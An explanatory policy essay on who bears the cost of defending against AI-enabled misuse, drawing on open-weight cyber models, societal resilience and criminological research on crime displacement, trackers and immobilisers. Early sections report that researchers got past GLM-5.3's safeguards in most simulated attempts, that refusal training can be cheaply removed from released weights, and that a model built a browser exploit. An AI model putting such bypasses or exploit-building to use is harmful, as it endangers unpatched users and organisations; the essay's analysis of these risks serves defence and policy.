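# Who should bear the cost of defence when AI makes misuse easy

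## The question and the parties who could pay

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. Criminals use AI models to write scam messages, break into computer networks and make sexual images of people without their consent. Some developers fear that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Most of these harms are older than AI. Each takes some mix of skill, money, time and access, and most people who might have wished to cause them lacked some part of that mix. A model lowers this barrier to misuse when it supplies the missing part.

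Attacks on web browsers are an example. Exploiting a flaw that a browser's maker had just fixed used to take a specialist, who had to read the code of the fix, work out what had been wrong, and write a program to break into machines that had not yet been updated. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built a working attack on Firefox unaided for about $1,000 of computing. Researchers ran the test, and a thief would still have to lure someone to the infected page and turn the stolen passwords into money. Those barriers remain, so a bank can still stop a crime that began with a browser attack.

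The maker of a model usually has the first chance to prevent misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users do, or restrict who gets access. When these developer safeguards fail, protection falls to potential victims and to institutions such as banks, hospitals and the maintainers of shared software. This raises the questions of whether protecting one target reduces harm or only shifts it to another, and who should pay.

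### How the burden moves downstream

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which is Anthropic's own account, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Until then, Anthropic's decision to restrict the model protected many organisations that had no part in it.

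Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, cost about half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability had developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai delayed the public release for two weeks of safety work, during which only chosen security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work. GLM-5.3 is therefore an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it and Z.ai no longer controls its use.

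Developers cannot regain control of a model once they release its weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access. Training a model to refuse survives the release, but people who hold the weights can often undo it cheaply. Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

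Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, so the comparison calls for some caution. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another recent open-weight model.

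AISI put the lag between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. It would then match models from early 2026 but fall somewhat short of Mythos Preview, a less alarming assessment than Anthropic's. On either estimate, defenders get a head start of roughly half a year, which is not long for a hospital with old computers.

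After that, protection depends on everyone downstream. In October 2026 researchers disclosed a run of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a growing behind-the-scenes effort to patch the internet, and takes reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. That may be right, but the organisations that employ or hire those responders are paying for their work.

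Keeping a model closed also limits defenders. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued small security teams and developers of free software need advanced defensive tools as much as a closed laboratory's selected partners do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that open release can strengthen a society's defences in ways that closed models cannot. In its analysis, the overall effect on risk depends on whether defences spread faster than capabilities improve and become available to people who would abuse them.

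### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) named the downstream work "adaptation". It means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which AI capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Developer safeguards and staged releases are therefore not adaptation, because they change the capabilities or their spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes mitigation, such as cutting emissions, from adaptation, such as building a sea wall.

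Bernardi and colleagues want both kinds of measure, but they expect control over capabilities to become less feasible as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more developers can afford a dangerous model, some will release one without safeguards. To prevent this, a government would have to supervise ever smaller firms and perhaps eventually private citizens.

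Bernardi and colleagues' framework places each measure on a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write personalised emails to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up their passwords. The manufacturer can make its staff's names and addresses hard to find, so that the criminal struggles to contact them. This is avoidance, which also includes the threat of punishment. Defence means making the emails fail, for instance by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens a sensitive file. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful, which is a form of remedy.

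Measures like these, which make a target harder or less rewarding to attack, are often called hardening. When the possible targets do the hardening or pay for it themselves, it is victim-side hardening. Hardening is not always adaptation, which concerns expected harm across society. A lock that sends a thief from one firm to another protects its buyer without reducing that harm. Bernardi and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and private entities to fund adaptation, but do not say how much each should pay.

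They use the word "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses it more broadly, to include how well a society withstands a shock, keeps working through it and recovers afterwards. The report describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Protocols for responding to a cyberattack are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. For most measures, the report found little concrete evidence of any effect against AI-enabled harm, and its examples, such as offline backups and the screening of DNA orders, come from responses to earlier threats. Shifting protection onto victims and institutions therefore means relying on measures that few people have tried against AI-enabled harm.

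*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a fourth pillar of its research agenda, on the grounds that the growth in incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

Funding has come more slowly. The British government's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that protect societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience. Bengio and colleagues still call the known sums small compared with investment in AI itself. They attribute the shortfall to externalities, the costs or benefits of a choice that fall on other people. The benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each contributor has reason to spend too little, and developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks their models create. Bengio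 and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much of the burden governments should take on.

### Three costs that a rule can separate

People debating who should pay for protection tend to conflate three burdens. The first is money, because somebody has to buy the software and pay the staff. The second is effort, because somebody has to install the update, fill in the form, wait for the delayed payment or put up with the extra step at login. The third is the residual loss, the harm that still happens after everyone has taken precautions, because no precaution is perfect.

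One law can give each of these to a different party. Suppose a government requires companies that make synthetic DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. The supplier pays for the screening system. Honest scientists do the paperwork and wait longer for their materials. If a dangerous order slips through and someone uses it to start an outbreak, the people who fall ill bear the loss. A clause making the supplier liable would move that loss to the supplier, up to the value of its assets and insurance, but scientists would still do the paperwork. The supplier might also raise its prices, which would make its customers pay for the screening even if the law required the supplier to fund it.

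Effort is the easiest of these burdens to overlook because it seldom appears in a budget. If a new security check takes ten seconds and each of a hospital's 1,000 employees goes through it ten times a day, the hospital loses about 28 hours of staff time daily, which a grant for the equipment does not replace.

### Who could carry them

The misuser is the obvious candidate to pay. Fines and damages charge the person who chose to do harm, and the threat of these or of prison deters some offenders. Many others are anonymous, live abroad or have no money, so what a court can recover from them rarely covers the damage.

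The developer made the capability available and can limit its use while it controls access. A court or regulator could also make it pay for harm its model assists. This is harder with open-weight models because, as Bengio and colleagues note, it is unclear who should be responsible for the harm once somebody else has modified the model.

An intermediary stands between the offender and the victim and can block the harm. Examples include banks that stop suspicious transfers, platforms that take down fake images, and DNA suppliers that refuse orders. The product maker is the firm or group that built the thing under attack, such as a car, a browser or hospital software. It can often fix a weakness once for every owner, which no single owner can do. But some product makers have no revenue to spend on repairs, because volunteers maintain much of the free software that large companies depend on.

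Potential victims know their own property and habits, and they must do some of the work themselves even if someone else pays, because a security fix protects only those who install it. Their ability to protect themselves varies widely. A large company may employ a security department, while a schoolgirl whose classmate has an app for making nude images has no effective precaution except never appearing in a photograph. Insurers collect premiums from many potential victims, compensate the few who suffer a loss, and can require precautions as a condition of cover. Taxpayers fund the police, research, and grants for equipment, and they often bear losses that nobody else will cover.

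A single organisation can have several of these roles. A bank is an intermediary when a customer sends money to a scammer and a potential victim when someone breaks into its own systems. As a rule of thumb, lawyers and economists put the cost on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest total cost.

### Whether hardening removes harm or moves it

Who pays for protection matters less if it only sends offenders to other targets. Criminologists encountered this problem long before AI when studying situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the opportunities for it, such as by fitting a steel shutter to a shop, rather than the people who commit it.

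The standing objection to blocking opportunities for harm is displacement, in which the harm moves to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. A burglar stopped by a shop's shutter may come before closing time, go in through the roof, or take up fraud. If the burglar robs the shop next door because it has no shutter, the harm has moved from a protected victim to an unprotected one, which is called a target switch. A measure can also reduce harm among people or places it did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, a burglar who knows that some shops in a street have silent alarms, but cannot tell which, may avoid the whole street.

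If a shutter costs £300 and saves a shopkeeper £500 in expected losses, the shopkeeper gains £200 by buying it. But if the burglar then takes the same £500 from next door, the street as a whole loses £300. If a silent alarm also costs £300 but saves its owner £200 and the neighbours £400, no shopkeeper acting alone will buy one, although the street would gain £300. Left to themselves, shopkeepers therefore buy too many shutters and too few alarms, so a subsidy makes sense for alarms but would be wasted on shutters.

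Automation may reduce the displacement of crime from protected targets to others. A burglar can rob only one shop at a time, so he has to choose, and protecting one shop may send him to another. A program that attacks every computer it can reach does not choose among them, so a firm that protects itself sends no additional attacks to its neighbours, which were already under attack. Displacement remains possible wherever part of the crime still takes a person's time, such as negotiating a ransom or moving the stolen money.

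## What evaluations of crime prevention found about displacement

Researchers can test whether shutters prevent burglaries or displace them to nearby streets by counting crimes before and after the shutters go up, both in the same street and in those around it. Studies of this kind on locks, cameras, lighting, identity checks and police patrols have found less displacement than most people expect. They provide the least evidence on whether offenders switch targets and on internet crime.

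### Types of displacement and diffusion

A measure can cause displacement and still reduce crime overall. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) evaluated a scheme that put locked gates across the alleys behind houses to stop burglars from reaching the back doors. Burglars eventually turned to front doors and other ways in, but crime in the area still fell substantially.

Some displacement leaves people better off than no prevention. The criminologists Barr and Pease (1990) called displacement benign when the overall outcome is better than before, as when a burglar turns to shoplifting, and malign when it is worse. Guerette's guide for American police, *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), also counts displacement as benign if fewer crimes reappear than the measure prevented, or if the harm spreads over many people after falling repeatedly on a few. It counts displacement as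 malign if offenders turn to more serious crimes or to more vulnerable victims, such as children or old people. Relying on potential victims to protect themselves risks malign displacement, because the people who cannot afford protection are often the least able to absorb a loss.

Clarke and Weisburd (1994) offered two explanations for the diffusion of benefits. Under deterrence, offenders avoid unprotected places because they cannot tell which places are protected, as with the silent alarms. Under discouragement, offenders conclude that the crime is no longer worth the effort. A burglar who meets good locks at three shops may go home without trying the fourth, which has none. Deterrence relies on a mistaken belief, so it may fade as offenders learn where the alarms are, whereas discouragement should last as long as the crime requires the extra effort.

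### Measuring the net effect

Raw counts can mislead, because crime may be rising or falling everywhere for unrelated reasons. Evaluators therefore compare three areas: the treated area, a nearby area to which crime might move, and a control area that is similar but beyond the measure's reach. Two formulas that combine the counts appear in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. In them, R is the number of crimes in the treated area, D the number in the nearby area and C the number in the control area, with b for before and a for after:

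Weighted displacement quotient = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

Total net effect = [Rb × (Ca/Cb) − Ra] + [Db × (Ca/Cb) − Da]

Suppose residents of one district fit new locks, and burglaries there fall from 200 to 150 a year while those nearby rise from 100 to 110. The control area has 1,000 in both years. The numerator of the quotient is 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.010 and the denominator is 0.150 − 0.200 = −0.050, so the quotient is −0.2. The minus sign indicates displacement, and the size means that a fifth of the improvement reappeared as crime nearby. A quotient below −1 would mean that displacement outweighed the improvement, while a positive one would indicate diffusion. The total net effect is 50 − 10 = 40 burglaries prevented. If the residents who bought the locks counted only the 50 fewer burglaries in their own district, they would overstate the benefit to the town by a quarter.

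The answer depends heavily on the control area. If burglaries there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, evaluators would have expected 180 in the treated area and 90 nearby without any new locks. The locks would then have prevented only 30 burglaries and displaced 20 of them, for a net reduction of 10 and a quotient of −0.67. The quotient also makes sense only if the treated area did better than the control area. If crime rose in both the treated and the nearby area, the quotient would be positive and the failure would look like diffusion.

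Guerette applies the formulas to a project in Lancashire, England, where police combined better lighting and fencing with enforcement and youth work in a deprived neighbourhood. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 nearby, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The total net effect is about 131 crimes prevented, of which about 27 would have happened outside the neighbourhood. Guerette gives the quotient as 0.411 and his counts produce 0.26, but both values indicate diffusion.

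### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many evaluators looked for more than one type of displacement, so the review covered 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Guerette's guide breaks down 572 of these observations by type.

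| What the offender might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place, which accounts for almost half of the observations. Across the other four types, evaluators found displacement in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. The figures for targets rest on only 80 observations, and evaluators may have looked for a switch of targets mainly where they already suspected one. Even so, the reassuring results for neighbourhoods do not necessarily hold for shifts from protected to unprotected victims.

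These percentages measure how often displacement occurred, regardless of its size. For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare its size with the reduction in crime in the treated area. Where crime did move to another place, the increase there tended to be smaller than that reduction.

Later reviewers measured the size of effects with an odds ratio, which compares the change in one area with the change in the control area. A ratio above 1 means that crime fell relative to the control area, and a ratio below 1 means that it rose. In the locks example, the control area did not change, so the ratio is 200/150, or 1.33, for the treated area and 100/110, or 0.91, for the nearby area. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* pooled such ratios from 16 evaluations of policing focused on particular places. The police generally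 reduced crime where they concentrated their efforts, and diffusion to the surrounding area was at least as likely as displacement. Braga, Papachristos and Hureau (2012) pooled 13 studies of policing at crime hot spots and found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits.

Offenders might travel further than the next few streets, so *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) examined measures in larger areas. It reviewed 43 studies and included 20 in a meta-analysis. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. Guerette describes a similar result from the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for poor neighbourhoods. Of 383 zones around the treated neighbourhoods, 23% showed diffusion, 2% displacement, and the rest neither.

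A newer review by CREST Research, a British publisher of security research, covered studies that appeared up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some, as did 30 of the 33 (91%) that tried to measure diffusion. CREST counted whole studies, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted observations, so its 55% for displacement can't be compared directly with their 26%. If a researcher looks for five types of displacement and has an independent 26% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 78%. The 91% for diffusion is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have been more inclined to measure diffusion when they could already see it.

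### Why offenders stayed put

Guerette attributes the modest amount of displacement to how motivated offenders are, what they know, and what other opportunities they have. Many offenders are opportunists. A shoplifter who takes the odd item from a local supermarket is unlikely to travel across town when the shop improves its security. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity after a failed attempt. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

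Knowledge limits even determined offenders. Burglars know the streets near their homes, friends and workplaces, but further away they are less sure which houses are empty and how to escape. Criminologists therefore expect displacement to weaken with distance, an effect they call familiarity decay. Offenders also need time to learn a new method, and other criminals may control the places they could move to. Guerette warns that these explanations are mostly theory, and that researchers have done little to test whether displaced crime follows these patterns.

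Some cases fit the theory well. After London police closed streets and stepped up patrols around one prostitution market, researchers saw little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had sold sex because it was an easy way to make money, and they stopped when it became harder and riskier. When new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, researchers checked a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have turned to and found no increase. That result is encouraging for banks, because fraudsters want money and could in principle have got it in other ways.

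Guerette expects people who steal for a living or to pay for drugs to switch more readily. Offenders who act out of anger are less likely to look for a substitute when their situation changes. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner, for example, gains nothing by attacking a stranger. That person may respond to hardening by trying another method, but will not switch targets.

### What the evaluators could have missed

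Only 14% of the examinations in Guerette and Bowers's review concerned displacement to other targets, the type that matters most when some victims can afford protection and others cannot. CREST found just one study with signs of it. In that study, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose after householders marked their property so that police could identify it if stolen. By contrast, Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2003) found that a burglary prevention scheme in Liverpool benefited unprotected homes nearby as well as the protected ones. Some of the best evidence on target switches comes from studies of car theft, which the next section covers.

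Guerette notes that most evaluators followed up for less than two years, although displacement can emerge gradually as offenders find new places and learn new methods. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, for instance, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, bypassing checks or providing access cards. CREST classes this as displacement to new offenders, which an evaluator who counted only break-ins would have missed.

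Most evaluators also looked for displacement close to the treated area, and crime that spreads thinly over a wider area is hard to detect. If 50 displaced burglaries land in a district that normally has 200, a researcher will notice the 25% rise. If they land across a country that has 200,000, the rise is 0.025%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Guerette adds that offenders may move into another police force's territory or take up crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Nearly all of these studies would count a burglar who switched to online fraud as a success for the prevention measure.

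Many studies also had weak methods. Most could not show that an increase in crime nearby came from the same offenders, or compare the amount of any crime displaced with the amount prevented. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that blocking one crime always causes another, but it mostly concerns offenders who had to be physically present.

### What changes when offenders work online

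The main reasons crime stayed put are weaker on the internet. A criminal who cannot get into one firm's email can try a firm in another country without leaving home. Local knowledge matters less, and an AI model can explain an unfamiliar system or write convincingly in a language the criminal does not speak. Changing target or method is therefore easier than it was for a burglar, though the criminal still has to notice the opportunity and want to take it.

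Few researchers have measured displacement in cybercrime. The best evidence comes from denial-of-service attacks, in which an offender floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, so customers need almost no technical skill. In December 2022, American, British and Dutch police began a campaign against booters. The FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest, which took about half the market offline. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used traffic to the seized sites and several records of attacks to track what happened afterwards.

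More than half of the seized booters came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but they drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the fall. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, with no clear effect on the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business or that customers found other services and methods. Police targeted suppliers and did not protect any victims, so the study shows how quickly offenders can replace a tool, but not whether protecting one victim endangers another.

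An earlier British campaign gives more direct evidence on that question. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues recount that the adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. Customers may have switched to targets abroad, but attacks there were already rising, and the adverts may simply have persuaded British customers to stop. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

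In a study of software flaws, Ransbotham and Mitra found that when someone discloses a flaw to the public immediately, the firms that monitor clients' networks become more vigilant, which limits the volume of attacks. They thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that attackers then concentrate on organisations without such a firm. Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture the way criminologists have tested burglary schemes.

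### What an attempt is worth to the attacker

Without such tests, simple arithmetic helps predict what offenders will do. Suppose each attempt at fraud has a 2% chance of bringing in £200, so it is worth £4 on average. If an attempt takes a criminal several hours, and he values that time at £50, the fraud does not pay. If an AI model does the same work for £1, he makes an average of £3 per attempt.

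If potential victims take precautions that halve the attacker's odds to 1%, their losses halve, but the attacks continue because an attempt is worth £2, which is still more than it costs. To make attacks unprofitable, the victims would have to reduce his odds below 0.5%, or below 0.05% if the cost of an attempt fell to 10p. People therefore need stronger protection to discourage an attacker when attempts are cheaper.

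Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued that cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort". He called an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Sending the same fake bank email to two million people costs little more than sending it to one million. Most types of attack were not scalable, because they required some work for each victim. Carefully researched personal emails fool more people than generic ones, but Herley put them in this group because somebody had to do the research.

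AI weakens that assumption. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers used to choose between attacking millions of people crudely and attacking a few with care. A language model can tailor an attack to each of many victims. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave models about half a million emails from employees of Enron, a failed energy company, and asked them to find passwords and embarrassing secrets. The cheapest models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, a small fraction of a cent per email. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 but found only half as many passwords and could not work out who was having an affair. Blackmailers could use such information to demand more than they would get by locking the victim's files.

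Carlini and colleagues also calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. Suppose each victim yields $5. If a specialist charges $100,000 to build the attack, the criminal needs more than 20,000 victims to make a profit. If a model builds it for $1,000, roughly what GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox cost, the criminal needs more than 200. Programs with few users have often escaped attack, even when their security was poor, because they were not worth the specialist's fee. Cheaper attacks remove that protection, even if the users have not changed their behaviour.

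### How careless people escaped, and why that may end

Before AI, most people who ignored security advice came to no harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why. In a survey they cite, 90% of users used the same password for several accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, as was usually assumed, nearly all of those people should have been victims.

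Florêncio and Herley's explanation is that an attacker cannot tell in advance who is careless, so he has to attack a crowd, pay for every attempt, and live on the average return. Their example is people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of customers do so, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Only one customer in a million then meets all three conditions. If 100 criminals try the same trick, they all break into the same account and have to share what is in it. The attack as a whole loses money, even though any particular customer with such a password looks like an easy target.

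People who take precautions therefore also protect those who don't, by discouraging attackers. This is a form of diffusion of benefits. In the fraud example, suppose an attempt costs £3.50 and half of the potential victims take the precautions. The attacker cannot tell which half, so his average chance of success falls from 2% to 1.5% and his expected return from an attempt is £3. Because this is less than the attempt costs, he gives up, and the people who took no precautions are safe as well.

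At £1 per attempt, this free ride ends because careful people no longer make the attacks unprofitable. The attacker still makes £2 on average when half of the victims are careful, and £1 when all of them are, so each person's safety depends more on their own precautions. The free ride also ends if AI lets the attacker identify careless people cheaply, because he can then skip everyone else and earn the full £4 per attempt. This selection used to be hard. Herley describes an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts when only one person in 10,000 is a worthwhile victim. He must find a sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among the rest.

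Florêncio and Herley found one defence that helps careful and careless people alike. If a bank detects and stops half of all fraudulent transfers, it halves the attacker's return from every customer. They suggest that a bank may gain more by improving this detection than by helping customers avoid being compromised.

### Displacement needs an offender with limited capacity

Whether protecting some people shifts harm to others also depends on how many people the attacker can reach. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 potential victims, half take precautions that reduce the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 1%. The table gives the number of successful frauds each month for three kinds of attacker.

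| Attacker | Attempts | Frauds before | Frauds after, hardened half | Frauds after, other half | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity, can see who has hardened | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Limited capacity, cannot see it | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Can try everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

If the attacker has time for only 1,000 attempts and can see who has taken precautions, he aims them all at the unprotected half. Frauds against that half double from 10 to 20, the total stays the same, and the spending on protection has only moved the harm. If he cannot see the precautions, he keeps choosing at random, and the total falls by a quarter without any extra danger to the unprotected. Whether a precaution benefits society can therefore depend on whether attackers can see it.

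When the attacker can try everyone, the hardened half suffers 50 fewer frauds and the other half suffers the same 100 as before. In that case, hardening reduces total harm by exactly as much as its buyers think it does, so the displacement objection fails.

But this protection costs much more in total. Suppose that precautions cost each person £1.50 a month. When the attacker could make only 1,000 attempts, the average person expected to lose 40p a month, and it would have been foolish to spend £1.50 to halve that loss. When he can try everyone, the expected loss is £4, and spending £1.50 to save £2 is reasonable. If all 10,000 people do so, they spend £15,000 a month to prevent £20,000 of fraud and still lose £20,000. The attacker takes that £20,000 after spending £10,000 on his attempts.

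Displacement can return, however, because few criminals can automate the movement of stolen money. According to Herley, stealing bank passwords is easy, even in large numbers, but turning them into cash is hard because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves rely on money mules, who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank notices, so the supply of mules limits the number of thefts.

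Suppose the attacker who can try everyone steals 200 passwords a month but has mules for only 20 transfers. After half of the customers harden their accounts, he steals 150 passwords but still makes 20 transfers. If he picks at random from the stolen accounts, thefts from the hardened half fall from 10 to about 7, while thefts from the other half rise from 10 to about 13. Harm has moved from protected to unprotected customers even though the attacker never looked for the unprotected ones. A bank that halved the number of mules would cut thefts to 10 a month, whether or not its customers had protected themselves.

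## Car theft: hidden trackers, immobilisers, and the Kia and Hyundai thefts

Target switching is easier to study in car theft than in most other crimes. Owners usually report the theft, and the report identifies the car's make, model and age, so researchers can check whether thieves left protected cars alone and took unprotected ones instead.

### Visible locks and hidden trackers

The economist Steven Shavell analysed these choices in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991). Suppose two neighbours each own a car and a thief will take one. Without locks, each owner has a 50% chance of losing 100, so expects to lose 50. A visible lock costs 30 and sends the thief to the other car, but if both cars have locks, the thief forces one at random. The table shows an owner's expected loss from theft plus the price of any lock.

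| | Neighbour has no lock | Neighbour has a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no lock | 50 | 100 |
| Owner has a lock | 30 | 80 |

Buying a lock saves each owner 20, whether or not the neighbour buys one. Both therefore buy one, and each expects to lose 80 instead of the 50 they would have expected to lose if neither had. The thief still takes 100, and the neighbours have spent 60 on locks. Both would buy a lock at any price below 50. They could agree not to buy locks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

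This depends on the thief always stealing one car. If some thieves give up when both cars are locked, or cannot force the lock, the locks prevent thefts and may be worth their price.

Hidden devices, like the silent alarms, create the opposite problem. Suppose a thief avoids both neighbours' cars if either might contain a tracker. One tracker then saves each neighbour 50. If it costs 60, neither will buy it alone, although it would save them 100 in total. In Shavell's analysis, owners tend to spend too much on precautions that divert thieves to other targets and too little on hidden ones that deter them from stealing at all.

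### What happened when thieves could not see the tracker

The American company LoJack sold a small radio transmitter that its installers hid inside the car. When an owner reported a theft, police could activate the transmitter and follow the signal. Thieves couldn't tell from the outside which cars had one, so they were as likely to take a car with LoJack as one without.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack's effects in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). LoJack needed regulators and police to cooperate before it could sell in a new area, so it reached different cities in different years. Ayres and Levitt used these differences to compare car theft in 57 American cities from 1981 to 1994. When the share of cars with LoJack rose by one percentage point, thefts fell by about 20% in large cities and 5% in the rest of the state. Other crimes did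 not change noticeably, so thieves do not seem to have turned to burglary or robbery.

So few trackers may have had such a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. If one car in 100 has a tracker, a teenager who steals one car has a 1% chance of picking one with a tracker. A professional who steals 100 cars a year has a 63% chance of taking at least one, and its signal may lead police to the garage where he strips the others. LoJack chose which markets to enter and may have preferred places with a lot of theft, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

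Ayres and Levitt estimated that people who bought the LoJack tracker received less than 10% of its total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more device was about 15 times its cost. Most of the benefit went to strangers whose cars had no tracker, which is why too few people bought one. An insurer that offers a discount for the device faces the same problem, because many of the thefts the device prevents would have led to claims on other insurers.

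### What happened when thieves could see it

In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack in all new cars of certain models, but only in some states, so thieves there could recognise the protected cars and avoid them. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro, in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013), found that thefts of these cars fell by 48%. Extra thefts in states without LoJack offset 18% of that reduction.

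Of every 100 thefts prevented, 18 reappeared in other states, so some people there were worse off. The buyers still kept far more of the benefit than in the American cities. The arms race between the two neighbours is too pessimistic a model for these thieves, because most of the prevented thefts did not move to another state.

### Requiring protection on every new car

An engine immobiliser prevents a car from starting unless it receives the right code from a chip in the key. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory on new cars from 1998. In *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used Dutch data on individual car models and their year of manufacture, and estimated that the device reduced the overall rate of car theft by about half on average between 1995 and 2008. The estimate accounts for thefts that shifted to older cars without the device. Preventing a theft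 cost about €1,500, which they judged to be a fraction of the benefit.

The rule succeeded where the neighbours' locks failed because an immobiliser still works when every car has one. The rule also leaves thieves with fewer easy targets each year as owners scrap old cars. During the transition, thieves turn to older cars, whose owners are often poorer.

The effect of steering locks depended on whether older cars had to have them too. West Germany required them on all cars in the early 1960s, and thefts fell. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) reported that thieves turned to older ones.

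### Kia and Hyundai: how videos removed the barrier

American law never required immobilisers. A federal standard, FMVSS 114, requires cars to have some protection against theft but lets the manufacturer choose the device. Most manufacturers fitted immobilisers anyway. They were standard on 92% of other brands' 2011 models but only 17% of Hyundai and Kia's, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) by IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers. Santiago's *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (2026) reports that both companies fitted immobilisers as standard to the same models in Canada.

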